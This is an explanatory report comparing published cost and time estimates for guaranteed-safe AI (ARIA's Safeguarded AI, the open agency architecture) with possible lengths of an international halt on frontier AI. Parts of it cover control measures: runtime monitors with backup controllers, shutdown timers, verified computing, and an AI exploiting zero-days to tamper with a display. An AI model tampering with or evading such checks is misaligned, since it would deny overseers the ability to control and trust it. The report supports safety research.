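# How long guaranteed-safe AI would take and what it would cost: the published estimates compared with possible lengths of a negotiated halt

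## What guaranteed-safe AI has to build, and what its published figures measure

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of approaches to AI safety in which an AI system comes with a mathematical argument that it will not cause unacceptable harm, or that the probability of such harm stays below a stated ceiling. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named and defined the family, and argues that testing alone is not enough. AI companies mostly check a model by asking it questions and having skilled people attack it, then fix whatever goes wrong. A clean result proves little. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways round its safety measures within a day of its release.

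Several research programmes are now pursuing guaranteed-safe AI, and they have published figures for time, money and staff. Those figures matter a good deal to people who want an international halt to frontier AI development, some of whom hope researchers would build guaranteed-safe systems during the halt.

Dalrymple and colleagues say guaranteed-safe AI needs three components. The *world model* is a mathematical description of the part of the world the AI acts on, including what is uncertain about it. The *safety specification* is a formal statement of which outcomes are unacceptable, or how probable they are allowed to be. The *verifier* is a program that checks whether the AI meets the specification relative to the world model. At its best, it produces a *proof certificate*, which a small trusted program can check.

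A guaranteed-safe system is a tuple ⟨π, m, ψ, V⟩. The policy π is the AI itself, which takes the history of observations and actions and returns a probability distribution over the next action. The world model m takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next, because some unknowns have no defensible probability (Knightian uncertainty). The specification ψ assigns each pair of policy and model a number between 0 and 1, and the verifier V computes or bounds that number. The system qualifies if V(π, m) falls in a permitted range.

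The definition also requires the world model to cover all potential future effects of the AI that are relevant to the specification, and meeting this requirement is much of the work.

### A controller for an electricity grid

Grid balancing is a common example in Safeguarded AI, the £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). A neural network would decide, every few minutes, which power stations and batteries on a national grid to turn up or down. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) puts the cost of balancing Britain's grid at £7 billion for 2022/3, while AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* puts it at over £3 billion a year. Either amount would fund a lot of work on safety proofs.

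The world model starts with the physics of generators, lines, voltage and frequency. It must also cover the weather, which changes wind and solar output, the protective switches that disconnect equipment, and the customers. Britain will add millions of electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries over the next decade, according to the University of Oxford's *SAGEflex project to address lack of rigorous AI safeguarding*. Nobody has an accurate equation for how people will use them. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing a set of possible behaviours for each person and requiring the proof to hold for all of them. This would presumably make the controller more cautious.

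Any cost estimate for the modelling has to include upkeep as well as construction. In *Safeguarded AI* (2024), the original thesis of the ARIA programme, the programme's designer, David "davidad" Dalrymple, lists keeping network models up to date with new rooftop solar as a separate task.

For the specification, Dalrymple offers this form, slightly simplified here:

P( someone is harmed with the AI in control, and would not have been had the AI done nothing ) < 10⁻⁴

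Evaluating it means running the model twice on the same possible day, with all the unknowns (weather, faults and demand) held the same. The controller acts in the first run but not in the second. The day counts against the controller only if some person is harmed in the first run but not in the second. The total probability of such days must be less than 1 in 10,000. Dalrymple gives that threshold as an example, not as a proposed standard.

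People still have to decide what "harmed" and "doing nothing" mean, and what period the bound covers. "Harmed" might or might not include an hour without heating. If "doing nothing" means that nobody balances the grid, the grid will fail, and almost any controller will look good by comparison. A sensible baseline would keep the present operators and automatic controls in place. If the bound of 1 in 10,000 covers one day and the operator renews it every morning, the permitted risk over a year can reach about 3.6%.

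The verifier then has to establish that the bound holds for every starting condition in a large, usually infinite, family of plausible ones. Simulation cannot cover an infinite family, which is why certificates matter. One type on Dalrymple's list, simplified, uses a function B that gives every state of the modelled grid a number, never below zero. B must be at least 1 wherever harm occurs and at most 0.0001 in every permitted starting state. While the controller is running, the expected value of B must never rise from one step to the next. If those conditions hold, then by a standard theorem of probability the chance of *ever* reaching a harmful state is at most 1 in 10,000. This bounds all harm under the controller, including any harm that the controller adds.

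Finding B may take an enormous search, which an untrusted AI can do. Checking B takes far less work. Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, uses the same example in *Safeguarded AI*, the second version of the thesis, dated May 2026. Ammann concedes that a closed-form proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable may be out of reach, and proposes learned certificates of the same general kind as B instead.

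A "guarantee" can be stronger or weaker, which affects how to read any estimate. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0 to level 10 and hold that strong guarantees need level 8 or above. The revised version of Dalrymple's 2024 thesis accepts levels 7 to 9. A level 7 verifier would cover every case only if it ran for ever, and when it stops, it gives no measure of how much it has missed. A programme could reach level 7 sooner than level 8 and still describe the result as guaranteed-safe AI.

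### When the model is wrong

A proof about the grid is based on the model m, so it applies to the real grid only as far as m is accurate. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for this. If m is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that provably meets its specification for n steps in the model will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.

A controller that acts every five minutes takes 288 steps a day. Even with a remarkably good model, whose ε is one in a million, the formula leaves up to 2.9 in 10,000 of risk uncovered after one day, nearly three times the 1 in 10,000 that the specification allows. After a year, it leaves about 10%. These are worst cases, since most modelling errors hurt nobody. But to keep the daily risk within the specification's limit, the engineers would need an ε below roughly one in 2.9 million, and they would have to support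 that number with measurements, because it is an assumption of the proof.

Real grids can fail in ways their operators don't expect. On 28 April 2025, continental Spain and Portugal lost all power. *28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), the expert panel's report published by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, describes it as the first blackout in Europe caused by rising voltage. The automatic defence plans started disconnecting customers but could not stop this type of failure. Many protection settings differed from the applicable requirements, and small generators, including household solar panels, dropped off the network as the voltage rose. The blackout did not involve AI, but a proof that assumed all equipment followed the written rules would not have applied to this grid, even if its logic was correct.

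In addition to the proof, Dalrymple and colleagues want a monitor that compares incoming measurements with the model's predictions, and a trustworthy backup controller that takes over when the two diverge. The backup is needed because nobody can simply switch off the system that controls a power grid. In the Spanish blackout, the lines to France and Morocco disconnected about 24 seconds after the first large loss of generation. A backup would have had to detect the problem and act within that time, and its designers would have needed a separate model that held under conditions the main model had missed.

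Dalrymple and colleagues give several answers to the objection that the world is too complicated to model. A world model can include its own uncertainty, so that a poor model yields a weak guarantee rather than a false one. Every safety method rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit. They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity must live in a world predictable enough to model.

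The point about explicit assumptions is good, but the last argument is weaker. An attacker needs only one plan that works, while the proof has to cover everything that might go wrong and rest on a model that human experts can audit. An adequate allowance for uncertainty may also be so wide that no useful controller can stay below the ceiling. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people must still examine carefully. So if proofs become cheaper, a guaranteed-safe grid may not become cheaper by as much.

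### Demonstration, sector deployment and society-wide defence

Published figures refer to different end points. The nearest is a *demonstration*, a working proof of concept in one narrow field. Dalrymple's 2024 thesis aimed for a system that beats existing operations on both performance and robustness in at least one such field, and its machine-learning strand allowed testing in simulation. For the power grid, that could mean a certified controller that balances a simulated network better than today's methods.

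*Sector deployment* means that one industry routinely uses a verified system. On a power grid, for example, the operator runs the controller in its control room, regulators accept the certificate, and somebody maintains the model. The thesis asked for a first step towards this, in which a single organisation keeps a real production system running. Researchers have already built learning-based controllers for power systems, but the lack of safety guarantees has kept operators from adopting them, according to the University of Oxford's *SAGEflex*.

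*Society-wide defence* is by far the largest target. It requires verified systems strong and widespread enough to protect society from dangerous AI, including AI that others built without any guarantee. One safe grid controller would not be enough, because water systems, telecommunications, the software they run on and DNA synthesis machines would also need protection against an adversary who looks for whatever the modellers left out.

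Simply multiplying an estimate for the first target won't give a reliable estimate for the last. Dalrymple's criteria for an early demonstration favour problems that scientists already understand and can measure well, and whose outcomes don't change greatly with small changes in starting conditions. Those criteria are sensible for a first project, but they make the time a demonstration takes a poor guide to the time needed for problems that don't meet them.

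### Why advocates of a halt care

A halt here means an agreement between states or companies to stop developing more capable general AI. Its advocates have to explain what the time is for, because if nothing is ready when the halt ends, development resumes with the same dangers and perhaps with more computing power available. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that campaigns for a halt, has drafted a treaty, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) lists research into the safe design of superhuman minds among the uses of that time. That leaves the method open. Guaranteed-safe AI is one candidate, and it is attractive for rival governments because each could check the other's certificates without much trust. But completing a demonstration during the halt would not make it safe to end the halt. That would require either society-wide defence or some other way of making the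 next generation of AI safe.

Proposals for a halt differ on whether people could keep using existing models. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would preserve access to current, safe applications, but a stricter halt could also withdraw the strongest models. That would slow work on what ARIA calls the gatekeeper, a workflow that lets an AI system act only where its safety has been verified, because it relies on frontier models to help write the world model and search for proofs. If a halt removed those models, people would have to do much of that work themselves.

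### Four kinds of number

The easiest figures to find are grant amounts. ARIA is backing eight projects with £22 million to test whether AI can help prove production software and hardware secure, according to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*. That is the amount one funder chose to spend on part of the problem, not an estimate of what secure software would cost, let alone society-wide defence.

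A *planned date* records an intention, which can change. Ammann's thesis gives the end of 2027 as the ARIA programme's end date because the funding period ends then, whether or not anyone has a certified grid controller. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the agency abandoned a competition for a dedicated machine-learning team shortly before applications closed because frontier models were improving so fast that he expected many of the needed capabilities to arrive anyway.

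A *deadline the plan must meet to matter* is set by when the result is needed. The best-known example is "<15 years", from Dalrymple's 2024 thesis. He argues that rival powers might agree to use superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees, if they could reach an adequate defence against rogue AI within that time and earn enough in the meantime. Fifteen years is the longest the powers would tolerate under his assumptions, not a forecast of how long the work will take. It does not describe a halt either, because the powers would keep using advanced AI throughout.

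Anyone planning a halt would most want an *estimate of the total work required*, which is the rarest of the four. The same thesis has something close to one, a chart that puts the research and development needed at 30 years as people currently perceive it, and at 10 years in "reality after a successful programme". The 10-year figure is Dalrymple's own judgement, which he uses in a simplified game between two rivals, and it depends on the programme succeeding first. It counts calendar years, not person-years, so it doesn't show how many people the work would need.

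## Roadmaps and cost claims in the open agency proposals

Some of the earliest figures for guaranteed-safe AI are for the open agency architecture, the design that ARIA's programme grew out of. Dalrymple's *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (December 2022) gave neither a budget nor a schedule. The figures came in Kolly and Segerie's *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (April 2023), which explained the design after discussions with Dalrymple, who proofread the text and wrote much of the annex that contains the roadmap.

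These figures are forecasts by the proposal's inventor and two sympathetic colleagues, made without a costed work plan. In March 2024 Dalrymple added a note to the 2022 draft calling it largely outdated, since the ARIA thesis had replaced it. But the figures are among the few that cover society-wide defence. Dalrymple wanted an AI system that would end the "acute risk period", the years in which somebody could cause a catastrophe with AI, and keep the situation stable while people worked on a fuller solution.

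### How the architecture works

Dalrymple separates three jobs: modelling the world, planning, and acting in real time.

The work starts with building the world model. AI systems close to human-level generality, which Dalrymple calls modellers, turn existing science into formal models, and people check these line by line. A version-control system, like the ones programmers use, records who has approved each change. Ideally each change is small enough for one expert in the field to understand completely. The model has to work at several scales. Kolly and Segerie give the example of a robot in a room with a chemistry experiment, where the model must include enough chemistry to rule out an explosion. Without the experiment, it can generally leave out the molecules. Where scientific theories compete, the model includes all of them, and plans are judged by the worst case. Dalrymple calls this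 treatment of uncertainty "infra-Bayesian".

Other AI systems, called elicitors, help people write safety requirements in the same formal language. They also look for situations where every requirement is met but people would still be unhappy. Dalrymple wrote in the comments under *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* that he wants several people to review and approve the requirements.

A planner then learns by trial and error inside the world model, while a simulator shows it ways its current policy could go wrong. A model checker tries to prove limits on how badly the policy can do. The people and governments involved will want different things, so a bargaining procedure chooses among the candidate policies. Their representatives then see a forecast of what would happen without the chosen policy and decide whether to deploy it.

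Once deployed, the top-level policy mostly writes instructions for narrow agents that do the work. Kolly and Segerie suggest a time limit of perhaps a week for the top-level policy and a minute for a narrow agent. If an agent hasn't shut down gracefully by its deadline, its reward turns negative. People can also delete the top-level policy and go back to the modelling stage.

### Four hypotheses

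Any estimate for this design takes four hypotheses for granted.

*Scientific sufficiency* is the hypothesis that people can build a world model accurate enough for the job and still understand all of it. Kolly and Segerie add that running the model must not take too much compute, because the planner trains on it. They think the model needs no physics deeper than quantum chemistry, since a planner that passes the checks would avoid risky physics. But they knew of no earlier infra-Bayesian simulation, and a formal language for joining models of different kinds didn't yet exist. They wanted researchers to address both gaps before going far with the rest of the project. Staffing could be difficult too. Vanessa Kosoy, one of the mathematicians behind infra-Bayesianism, told them that only three people fully understood the main series of texts on it.

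*Deontic sufficiency* is the hypothesis that a list of formal requirements, well short of a full account of human values, can keep humanity safe. Dalrymple's analogy is that you can protect your hearing by keeping sound below 80 decibels, without understanding music. He hopes to express most requirements as boundaries that the AI must not cross, such as the one around a person's body. That would cover deaths from violence or a pandemic, but it probably wouldn't let the AI prevent deaths from cancer, because cancer grows inside the boundary.

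How long such a list has to hold matters a lot. Kolly and Segerie report that Dalrymple was optimistic about keeping people safe for a few weeks, until somebody found a better solution, and they warn that relying on a partial solution for decades could be risky. Yet the 2022 draft suggests that the founding coalition might set the top-level policy's time limit at "some number of decades".

*Model-checking feasibility* is the hypothesis that a program can prove useful bounds on what a trained policy will do. Dalrymple's version also requires this to become possible soon enough for a coalition to gain by switching to the method. Researchers could verify far larger neural networks in 2022 than in 2017, but Kolly and Segerie note that model checking for agents trained by trial and error worked only in simple environments. In the discussion under *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope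 to solve them* (August 2023), Dalrymple did not expect existing methods to scale well and thought the hard part was a good framework for composing world models.

*Time-bounded optimisation* is the hypothesis that training can produce agents whose objectives don't depend on what happens after a set time. Dalrymple calls this a shutdown timer and was "pretty confident" in the hypothesis.

He also argues that if any of the four hypotheses is false, people will find out before deployment, so the attempt would fail without causing a catastrophe. This still leaves a problem for anyone planning a halt around the project, since the world could use up years of a hard-won agreement before learning that a hypothesis is false.

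Dalrymple largely agreed when a reader of the August 2023 list doubted that the unfinished mathematics would be ready in time. He called the architecture more a research agenda than an engineering plan and thought it "only about 30% likely to work in time". A supporter who had spent more than 20 hours with him gave it a 10–20% chance of becoming, within a couple of years, a credible alternative to scaling up language models.

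We can't work out from the 30% how much a halt would help. It could help a great deal if most of the other 70% is lack of time, but if most of it is the chance that a hypothesis is false, more years would mainly produce a clearer negative result.

### Cheaper than the Large Hadron Collider

The only cost claim compares the world model with the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva that cost several billion dollars. Kolly and Segerie report that Dalrymple considers the model one of humanity's most significant science projects but expects it to cost less than the collider. They give no breakdown. The claim appears in their discussion of scientific sufficiency, so it seems to cover only the simulation, not the planner, the secure computers or the diplomacy. It is also a very loose upper limit, since the collider cost dozens of times as much as the whole ARIA programme.

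To make the world model sound achievable, Kolly and Segerie point out that people have already built Microsoft Flight Simulator and The Sims. They think it would be "only a bit more difficult" to extract the necessary knowledge from 2 million scientific papers, only a handful of which contain crucial information.

They don't convert the papers into labour, so the rough calculation here is not theirs. If a person spends one hour on each paper, the review takes 2 million hours, or about 1,100 person-years at 1,800 working hours a year. A staff of 1,000 would finish in about 13 months, and a staff of 100 in about 11 years. At $200,000 per person-year, the review would cost about $220 million, well below the price of the collider.

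An hour may be enough to decide whether a paper matters, but probably not to check a formal model of its contents line by line. At eight hours per paper, the review would take about 8,900 person-years and cost about $1.8 billion. Dalrymple says at least three people have reviewed every line of Google's code, which is part of why he hopes the formal model can be reviewed. If three people each spent a day on every paper, the review would take about 27,000 person-years and cost about $5.3 billion, which is in the same range as the collider's cost. But if AI could reliably discard 99% of the papers, the three-person review would take only about 270 person-years.

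So the answer varies a hundredfold depending on how much of the selection people can safely leave to AI, which can't be determined from the 2023 figures. The calculation also excludes the work of making the separate models fit together, which Dalrymple thinks is the hard part.

Several readers thought the proposal underestimated the scale of the work. A later reviewer, writing under *Davidad’s Bold Plan for Alignment*, found it very implausible that a good enough simulation would be as easy as building the collider. A commenter with years of experience in quantum chemistry objected to the claim that the model "only" has to reach that level of detail. Simulating how atomic nuclei move in a cube one nanometre across can take hundreds of processor cores several days, and simulations can't reliably predict whether a material will be a superconductor. The same commenter didn't think this ruled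 out the plan, because people could test the AI's scientific proposals in secure laboratories. Another commenter suggested training a specialised model for the chemistry, as AlphaFold was for proteins.

The model may not need equal detail everywhere. Asked whether it would have to simulate human behaviour and politics, one of the post's authors gave a "very simplified, probably wrong" version of Dalrymple's view. In this version, physics and chemistry need a fine model, economics and politics can use a coarser one, and nobody should simulate millions of people. This would save a lot of work, but the author remained a bit sceptical without a mathematical model of human boundaries or a convincing prototype.

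A few people have also guessed how long the work would take. Kolly and Segerie expect the world model to need a new programming language. One commenter thought such a language might need about five years, and wide adoption by industry, to lose most of its bugs and acquire the usual libraries. Another thought the simulation would take "closer to 60 years than 6". In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, the speaker considers a much narrower proposal, making DNA synthesis machines prove that their products are safe for humans, and likens it to a thousand years of progress in microbiology, presumably not as a literal forecast. These guesses differ widely, even though they come from informed readers, and none of these people shows a calculation either, so their guesses are no firmer than Dalrymple's.

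### Verified computers and robot factories

A commenter, Fabien, raised a question about cost using the example of a screen that reliably shows which program a computer is running. An AI could tamper with the screen through a zero-day, a software flaw that the makers don't yet know about, so Fabien asked whether the world model has to contain every zero-day. Fabien thought the collider comparison would fail if the only alternative is to verify all the software and hardware and if verified computers cost much more than ordinary ones.

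Another commenter suggested that it would be easier to reject any action that the model can't show with high confidence to be safe. The AI would then learn to prefer simple actions that are easy to verify. Fabien agreed that proofs about single actions looked easier than proofs about a whole computer, but didn't expect anything competitive soon for an AI that does useful work.

The argument continued in 2024 in replies to the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues. One critic said that if the world model can't distinguish a zero-day from safe code, nobody will be allowed to run any code, and that distinguishing them probably takes nearly as much intelligence as the AI itself has. The critic thought a sufficiently predictive, interpretable world model was very likely unworkable "even with vast amounts of AI labor". A defender answered that the model has to predict only the variables in the safety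 specification, just as engineers can prove that a bridge will survive an earthquake of a given size without modelling the Earth's climate.

The defender is right about narrow specifications, such as a rule that an AI must never communicate outside one channel. But the open agency architecture is supposed to prevent catastrophes in general, and there the critic's argument is stronger, because so many things can lead to a catastrophe.

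Dalrymple's August 2023 list answers part of Fabien's question. He wants the computing environment and the programs that check the proofs to be formally verified before anyone trains a model large enough to cause a serious accident. He cites HACMS, an American military research programme, as a demonstration that software isolation can be unhackable. He concedes that doing the same for AI computing would take "a large amount of software engineering effort", but gives no figure. His requirement covers the machines that train and run the AI, but doesn't specify what the world model would have to contain about everyone else's computers.

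The reviewer who doubted the collider comparison also asked how anyone would build and run a provably safe robot factory, which seemed like the minimum for a useful AI. In conversation, the reviewer found Dalrymple much more optimistic about existing AI. They apparently disagreed about whether systems from before mid-2024 could run a Tesla factory for a year, without people, at more than a tenth of normal productivity. That disagreement is about capability and doesn't address the reviewer's objection about proof. Even if an AI could run the factory well, proving it safe would still require a model of the machines, the software and the robots leaving the building.

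### The four stages and what became of them

The 2023 roadmap shows the fastest case, in which everything goes as quickly as possible.

| Stage | Planned date | Plan | Position about two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Research | Third quarter of 2023 | Theory and small prototypes | Theory in progress at ARIA, most prototypes missing |
| 2. Industry projects | Fourth quarter of 2023 | First projects inside AI companies | Skipped |
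| 3. Laboratory commitments | Late 2024 or 2025, no later than 2028 | Companies formally agree to invest more | ARIA funding and a joint position paper |
| 4. International consortium | By 2029 | Countries and companies build the architecture together | Not yet due |

The last column follows a review by one of the post's authors, who judged the project on track in its non-technical aspects and behind in its technical ones. ARIA had hired Dalrymple as a programme director, and the reviewer thought Dalrymple had jumped straight to stage 3.

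That seems generous, because the roadmap defines stage 3 as a formal arrangement in which laboratories collectively invest more in the architecture, and a public funder's money, though useful, doesn't commit any laboratory to anything. The roadmap listed the joint paper by Dalrymple and colleagues as one of the things needed to *reach* stage 3. The reviewer was impressed by the coalition-building but still thought the plan was "probably not going to happen in time".

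The reviewer worried most about the lack of prototypes. Stage 1 included an "infra-Bayesian Super Mario", a toy version of the method in a video game, which researchers would then adapt to smart electricity grids. Nobody had built it, and the reviewer argued that somebody should have by then if it was easy, and that people needed to know if it was hard. The idea may not have been well defined, since a commenter who had studied infra-Bayesianism under Kosoy for half a year had no idea what the phrase meant and said that Kosoy couldn't guess either. ARIA later invited proposals for small self-contained prototypes, including in Atari games.

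In the roadmap, 2029 is when the consortium should exist, and there is no date for a finished system. The commenter who guessed 60 years instead of 6 seems to have mistaken the six years from 2023 to 2029, which lead only to the start of the joint project, for the time needed to build the simulation. Dalrymple chose the date so that people who favour rapid AI progress would not experience the plan as a slowdown, rather than by estimating how long the work would take.

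### A year without larger models

Kolly and Segerie list several of their own criticisms, beginning with the expense of training an AI in this way. They write that major laboratories would have to agree to stop developing ever larger models "for at least a year", or longer if the simulation needs a lot of computing.

This is one of the few estimates of a halt's length from anyone connected with guaranteed-safe AI. It is a minimum, offered as an objection and without a calculation, so it doesn't establish how long the method would take. Kolly and Segerie connect it with the cost of training, so it probably covers the training but not the years of modelling and persuasion before that.

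The halt would also have to start when the modellers are almost general AI but not yet too dangerous. Kolly and Segerie suspected in 2023 that writing the world model would take more ability than publishing papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They regarded the ability to publish there as the threshold at which AI could start improving itself. An early halt might therefore leave the project with modellers that are too weak, and a late one might come after the danger has begun.

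Dalrymple's August 2023 list goes further than a year. To address the danger that somebody else will deploy unsafe superintelligence first, he proposes an effectively global limit on computing power, enforced by monitoring. So the architecture already assumes much of what a halt agreement would have to provide. The roadmap's reviewer found international coordination "an even bigger bottleneck" than expected.

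### Starting with smaller models

Two other groups wanted to avoid building so much before anyone could use it. The AI Objectives Institute, a non-profit that works on public input into AI, published *Roadmap for a collaborative prototype of an Open Agency Architecture* in May 2023. The plan, by Turan, Collins and colleagues with contributions from Dalrymple and Segerie, divides the early work into nine small projects, one of them optional. The first uses would be funding decisions, bargaining and energy allocation, where an incomplete system could still be useful and its users could report what went wrong.

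Participatory budgeting, in which residents decide how to spend public money, shows how small the first step is. There is a finite set X of proposals and a total budget b. A possible decision is a function f that gives each proposal a non-negative amount of money, subject to

Σ f(i) ≤ b, summed over all proposals i in X.

A language model would translate a plain description of the problem into this form. The formula defines the possible decisions but not their consequences. The simplest way to predict those is to have a council of experts write down what they think will happen. An even simpler version of the system needs no model of consequences, because people state their preferences about the spending itself.

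This is a cheap way to start, and it would test whether people can agree on formal descriptions of a decision. It would provide much less information about the cost of a world model, because it uses experts' judgement instead of one. Turan and colleagues leave most of the work on model checking and simulation to parallel projects, and give no dates or budget. The author who reviewed the 2023 roadmap believed that people at the institute had tried to build something, but knew of no public result.

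The Gaia Network, proposed in December 2023, connects local models so they can exchange information. Each model covers one thing, such as a plot of farmland, and is continually corrected against new measurements. The network's designers doubted that a scientific collaboration like CERN's could grow a thousandfold without breaking down. They wanted many businesses and scientists to contribute because they already found the models useful.

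Unlike the institute, they had a prototype. In the first half of 2023 they used GPT-4 to help turn expert knowledge, scientific literature and field reports into a probabilistic model of land use. Working with partners that included an organisation in Colombia, they combined the model with satellite data and reports from farming and conservation projects. They did not turn the prototype into a finished product because they lacked funding. In the discussion under *Gaia Network* (January 2024), a co-author agreed with a reader that the network's chances of success and of adoption were low.

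The network is easier to start because it omits most of what makes the open agency architecture expensive. Its local models use ordinary approximate statistics, and nobody has to prove that an action is safe before taking it. The designers think they could later make the network as strict as Dalrymple's original if the necessary mathematics and political support become available, but they don't estimate the cost or time required.

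## Budget, staff and milestones of the UK Safeguarded AI programme, and what became of them

ARIA funded Dalrymple's Safeguarded AI programme with £59 million, whereas the Gaia Network lacked the money to get past a prototype. ARIA also published sums, team sizes and dates for nearly every part of the programme, so, unlike with the open agency proposals, we can compare a costed plan with what happened.

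The planned end point was one convincing demonstration in a narrow field. When ARIA (2024) launched the programme, its chief executive, Ilan Gur, said that a proof of concept would change how people think about AI safety. In its August 2024 call for applications projects, ARIA also set a stretch goal that an operator in some industry would be using a verified system in its everyday work by 2028. The ultimate ambition was society-wide defence, but none of the programme's milestones covered it. In its April 2024 call for theory projects, ARIA imagined a combined model of every process critical to protecting humanity from catastrophe, which a global network of AI systems would use to keep each other in check.

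### How ARIA divided the money

ARIA split the programme into three technical areas (TAs). The first, now called tooling, would produce a mathematical language for world models and specifications, plus software for writing, storing and checking them. The second would adapt frontier AI models to help write the world models and find proofs. The third would apply the results in industries such as energy, transport and healthcare. ARIA later cancelled the second area and renumbered the third, so "TA2" means machine learning in its older documents and applications in its newer ones.

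ARIA published two more calls, one for software tools in February 2025 and one for machine learning in April 2025. Innovate UK Business Connect's notice for applicants, *ARIA: Safeguarded AI - TA1.4 Sociotechnical Integration*, gives the sum for work on social and political questions, such as how people should agree on an acceptable level of risk.

| Part | Planned money | Planned teams | Planned period |
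|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | Up to £3.5m, then about £1.9m | 10–16 awards at first | To September 2025, then to September 2026 |
| Software and interfaces | £14.2m | 3–6 | 27–30 months from June 2025 |
| Social and political questions | £3.4m | 2–6 | Up to 18 months |
| Machine learning, preparation | £1m | Up to 5 | 3.5 months in 2025 |
| Machine learning, main award | £18m | 1 | 2026 and 2027 |
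| Applications, pilot studies | £5.4m | About 10 | To March 2026 |
| Applications, products | £8.4m | 2–4 | 2026 and 2027 |

These sums add up to £55.8 million, or about 95% of the budget. They are ceilings and estimates, so the amounts awarded may differ. ARIA gives the last sum as £8.4 million in one place and £8.2 million in another.

ARIA started with theory because, as it told applicants, most of the programme depended on whether that work made progress. The theorists had to define the languages in which people, and later AI systems, would write world models, specifications and proof certificates. They were to produce a single document about as long as a dissertation.

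ARIA wanted the languages to provide one framework that could express and combine different kinds of model, such as differential equations for a transmission line and a network of moving goods for a supply chain. The framework had to handle Knightian uncertainty as well as ordinary probability, and represent a neural network with 100 million parameters without treating it as a black box. A small change to a model should also need only a small change to the proof. For the electricity grid, this last requirement could decide whether the method is affordable, since no operator could redo the whole proof every time another street installs solar panels.

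ARIA didn't expect any applicant to solve all of this. Each would take one problem that looked critical, and ARIA hoped a single solution would emerge for one lead author to write up. That is a reasonable way to run exploratory research, but it makes the delivery date little more than a guess. Theory received less than a tenth of the planned budget, although everything else depended on it.

ARIA had expected to fund 10 to 16 theory projects but funded 22, according to its project list of June 2026. By September 2026, ARIA's *Funded projects* marked at least seven of them as closed and at least eleven as active. Kosoy, whose infra-Bayesian mathematics the open agency architecture relied on, led one of the closed projects. The "closed" label isn't good evidence that a project failed, because it may only mean that a grant ran out, and ARIA had always planned to spend less on the second phase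 of theory than on the first.

The software teams had more money and more conventional work. One group would build the backend, the program that stores models and specifications, records every change and checks proofs in several formats. Another would build interfaces that let users such as energy engineers correct a model without knowing the underlying mathematics. ARIA wanted to review each team after 12 months and close projects with no viable way forward.

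ARIA wanted the pilot teams working on applications to begin with customers. They would work out what an industry needed, collect data, and write a series of test problems by hand, from simple to complex. *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (University of Oxford, 2025) reports that nine teams across the UK received funding in April 2025. One of them, from the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built a library of mathematical models of supply-chain processes. The interviews were for the first stage of one project in one industry, and a faster proof search would not shorten that work.

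### The £18 million organisation

The largest single award was for machine learning. ARIA wanted to answer a specific criticism: that even if people could specify real-world safety, training an AI that provably meets the specification would not be economically competitive. The winning team would take an existing frontier model and adapt it to do four things:

- help experts write world models
- draw correct conclusions from those models
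- check whether a given plan meets the specification
- train a controller and a backup for it

The controller then had to beat systems without any certificate, such as ordinary language-model agents, on both performance and robustness.

ARIA thought these capabilities would be dangerous in the wrong hands, so it also wanted a new kind of institution. The host had to be a UK non-profit with a board whose only mission was to serve humanity and security good enough to stop anyone stealing its models. Companies and universities could set up an affiliated non-profit but couldn't host the work themselves. In ARIA's June 2025 call for the main award, applicants could write up to 40 pages on how they would run the organisation and only 10 on the research. They also had to show at least £3.6 million in conditional commitments from other funders, which would have brought the total to at least £21.6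 million over two years.

ARIA paid separately for teams to write such proposals. It offered £1 million to up to five teams, each with the equivalent of one or two full-time staff, to spend 3.5 months on a technical roadmap and an organisational plan. ARIA said afterwards that it had funded "a handful of teams". It had warned from the start that it might not award the £18 million to anyone.

That is what happened, although not because ARIA had read the proposals and judged them inadequate. As the deadline of 1 October 2025 approached, Dalrymple mentioned to Ammann and to ARIA's chief technology officer that they would probably select no team. In an interview ARIA published that November, he says every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected. Measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI capabilities, had also exceeded expectations. He now expected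 many of the capabilities he had wanted to fund to arrive soon anyway, so a dedicated team seemed much less useful. The technology officer asked why they didn't stop immediately, and the chief executive agreed that they should.

ARIA had partly anticipated this problem. In April it had asked applicants to predict how their results would improve over two years, allowing for general progress in AI and "assuming no slowdown". An applicant who answered honestly might have struggled to show that the £18 million would make much difference. The most expensive item in the plan became obsolete in about six months, between that call and the October deadline.

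Dalrymple was probably right about software. By May 2026, Ammann could cite a test in which Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit by itself, a job the testers estimated would take 2 to 17 weeks of human engineering. It is less clear that general progress would produce controllers with certified backups. Rebuilding an existing program is also rather different from writing an accurate model of a power grid, because there is no finished model to copy.

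General progress in models from Anthropic or OpenAI did not replace the non-profit, which was to approve the requirements for the software, take over its maintenance in 2027, and decide who could use the most dangerous capabilities. Dalrymple was relying on capabilities that companies had yet to develop, so if a halt had begun in October 2025, ARIA might have needed the £18 million team after all.

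### Where the money went

ARIA moved the £18 million to tooling. According to Ammann, this increased the scope of the toolkit and the speed of delivery. Dalrymple had designed the tools for controlling physical systems, but he now wanted them to cover software, computer hardware, groups of AI agents and even informal knowledge too.

The backend changed most. Existing proof software is built for people to write the proofs, usually in text files, whereas Ammann wants a database designed for large numbers of AI agents working at once. Each agent has its own copy of the models and specifications. It can submit a change with a proof that the change preserves the required properties, and the database accepts the change only if the proof is valid. The database keeps failed attempts and counterexamples so other agents can learn from them.

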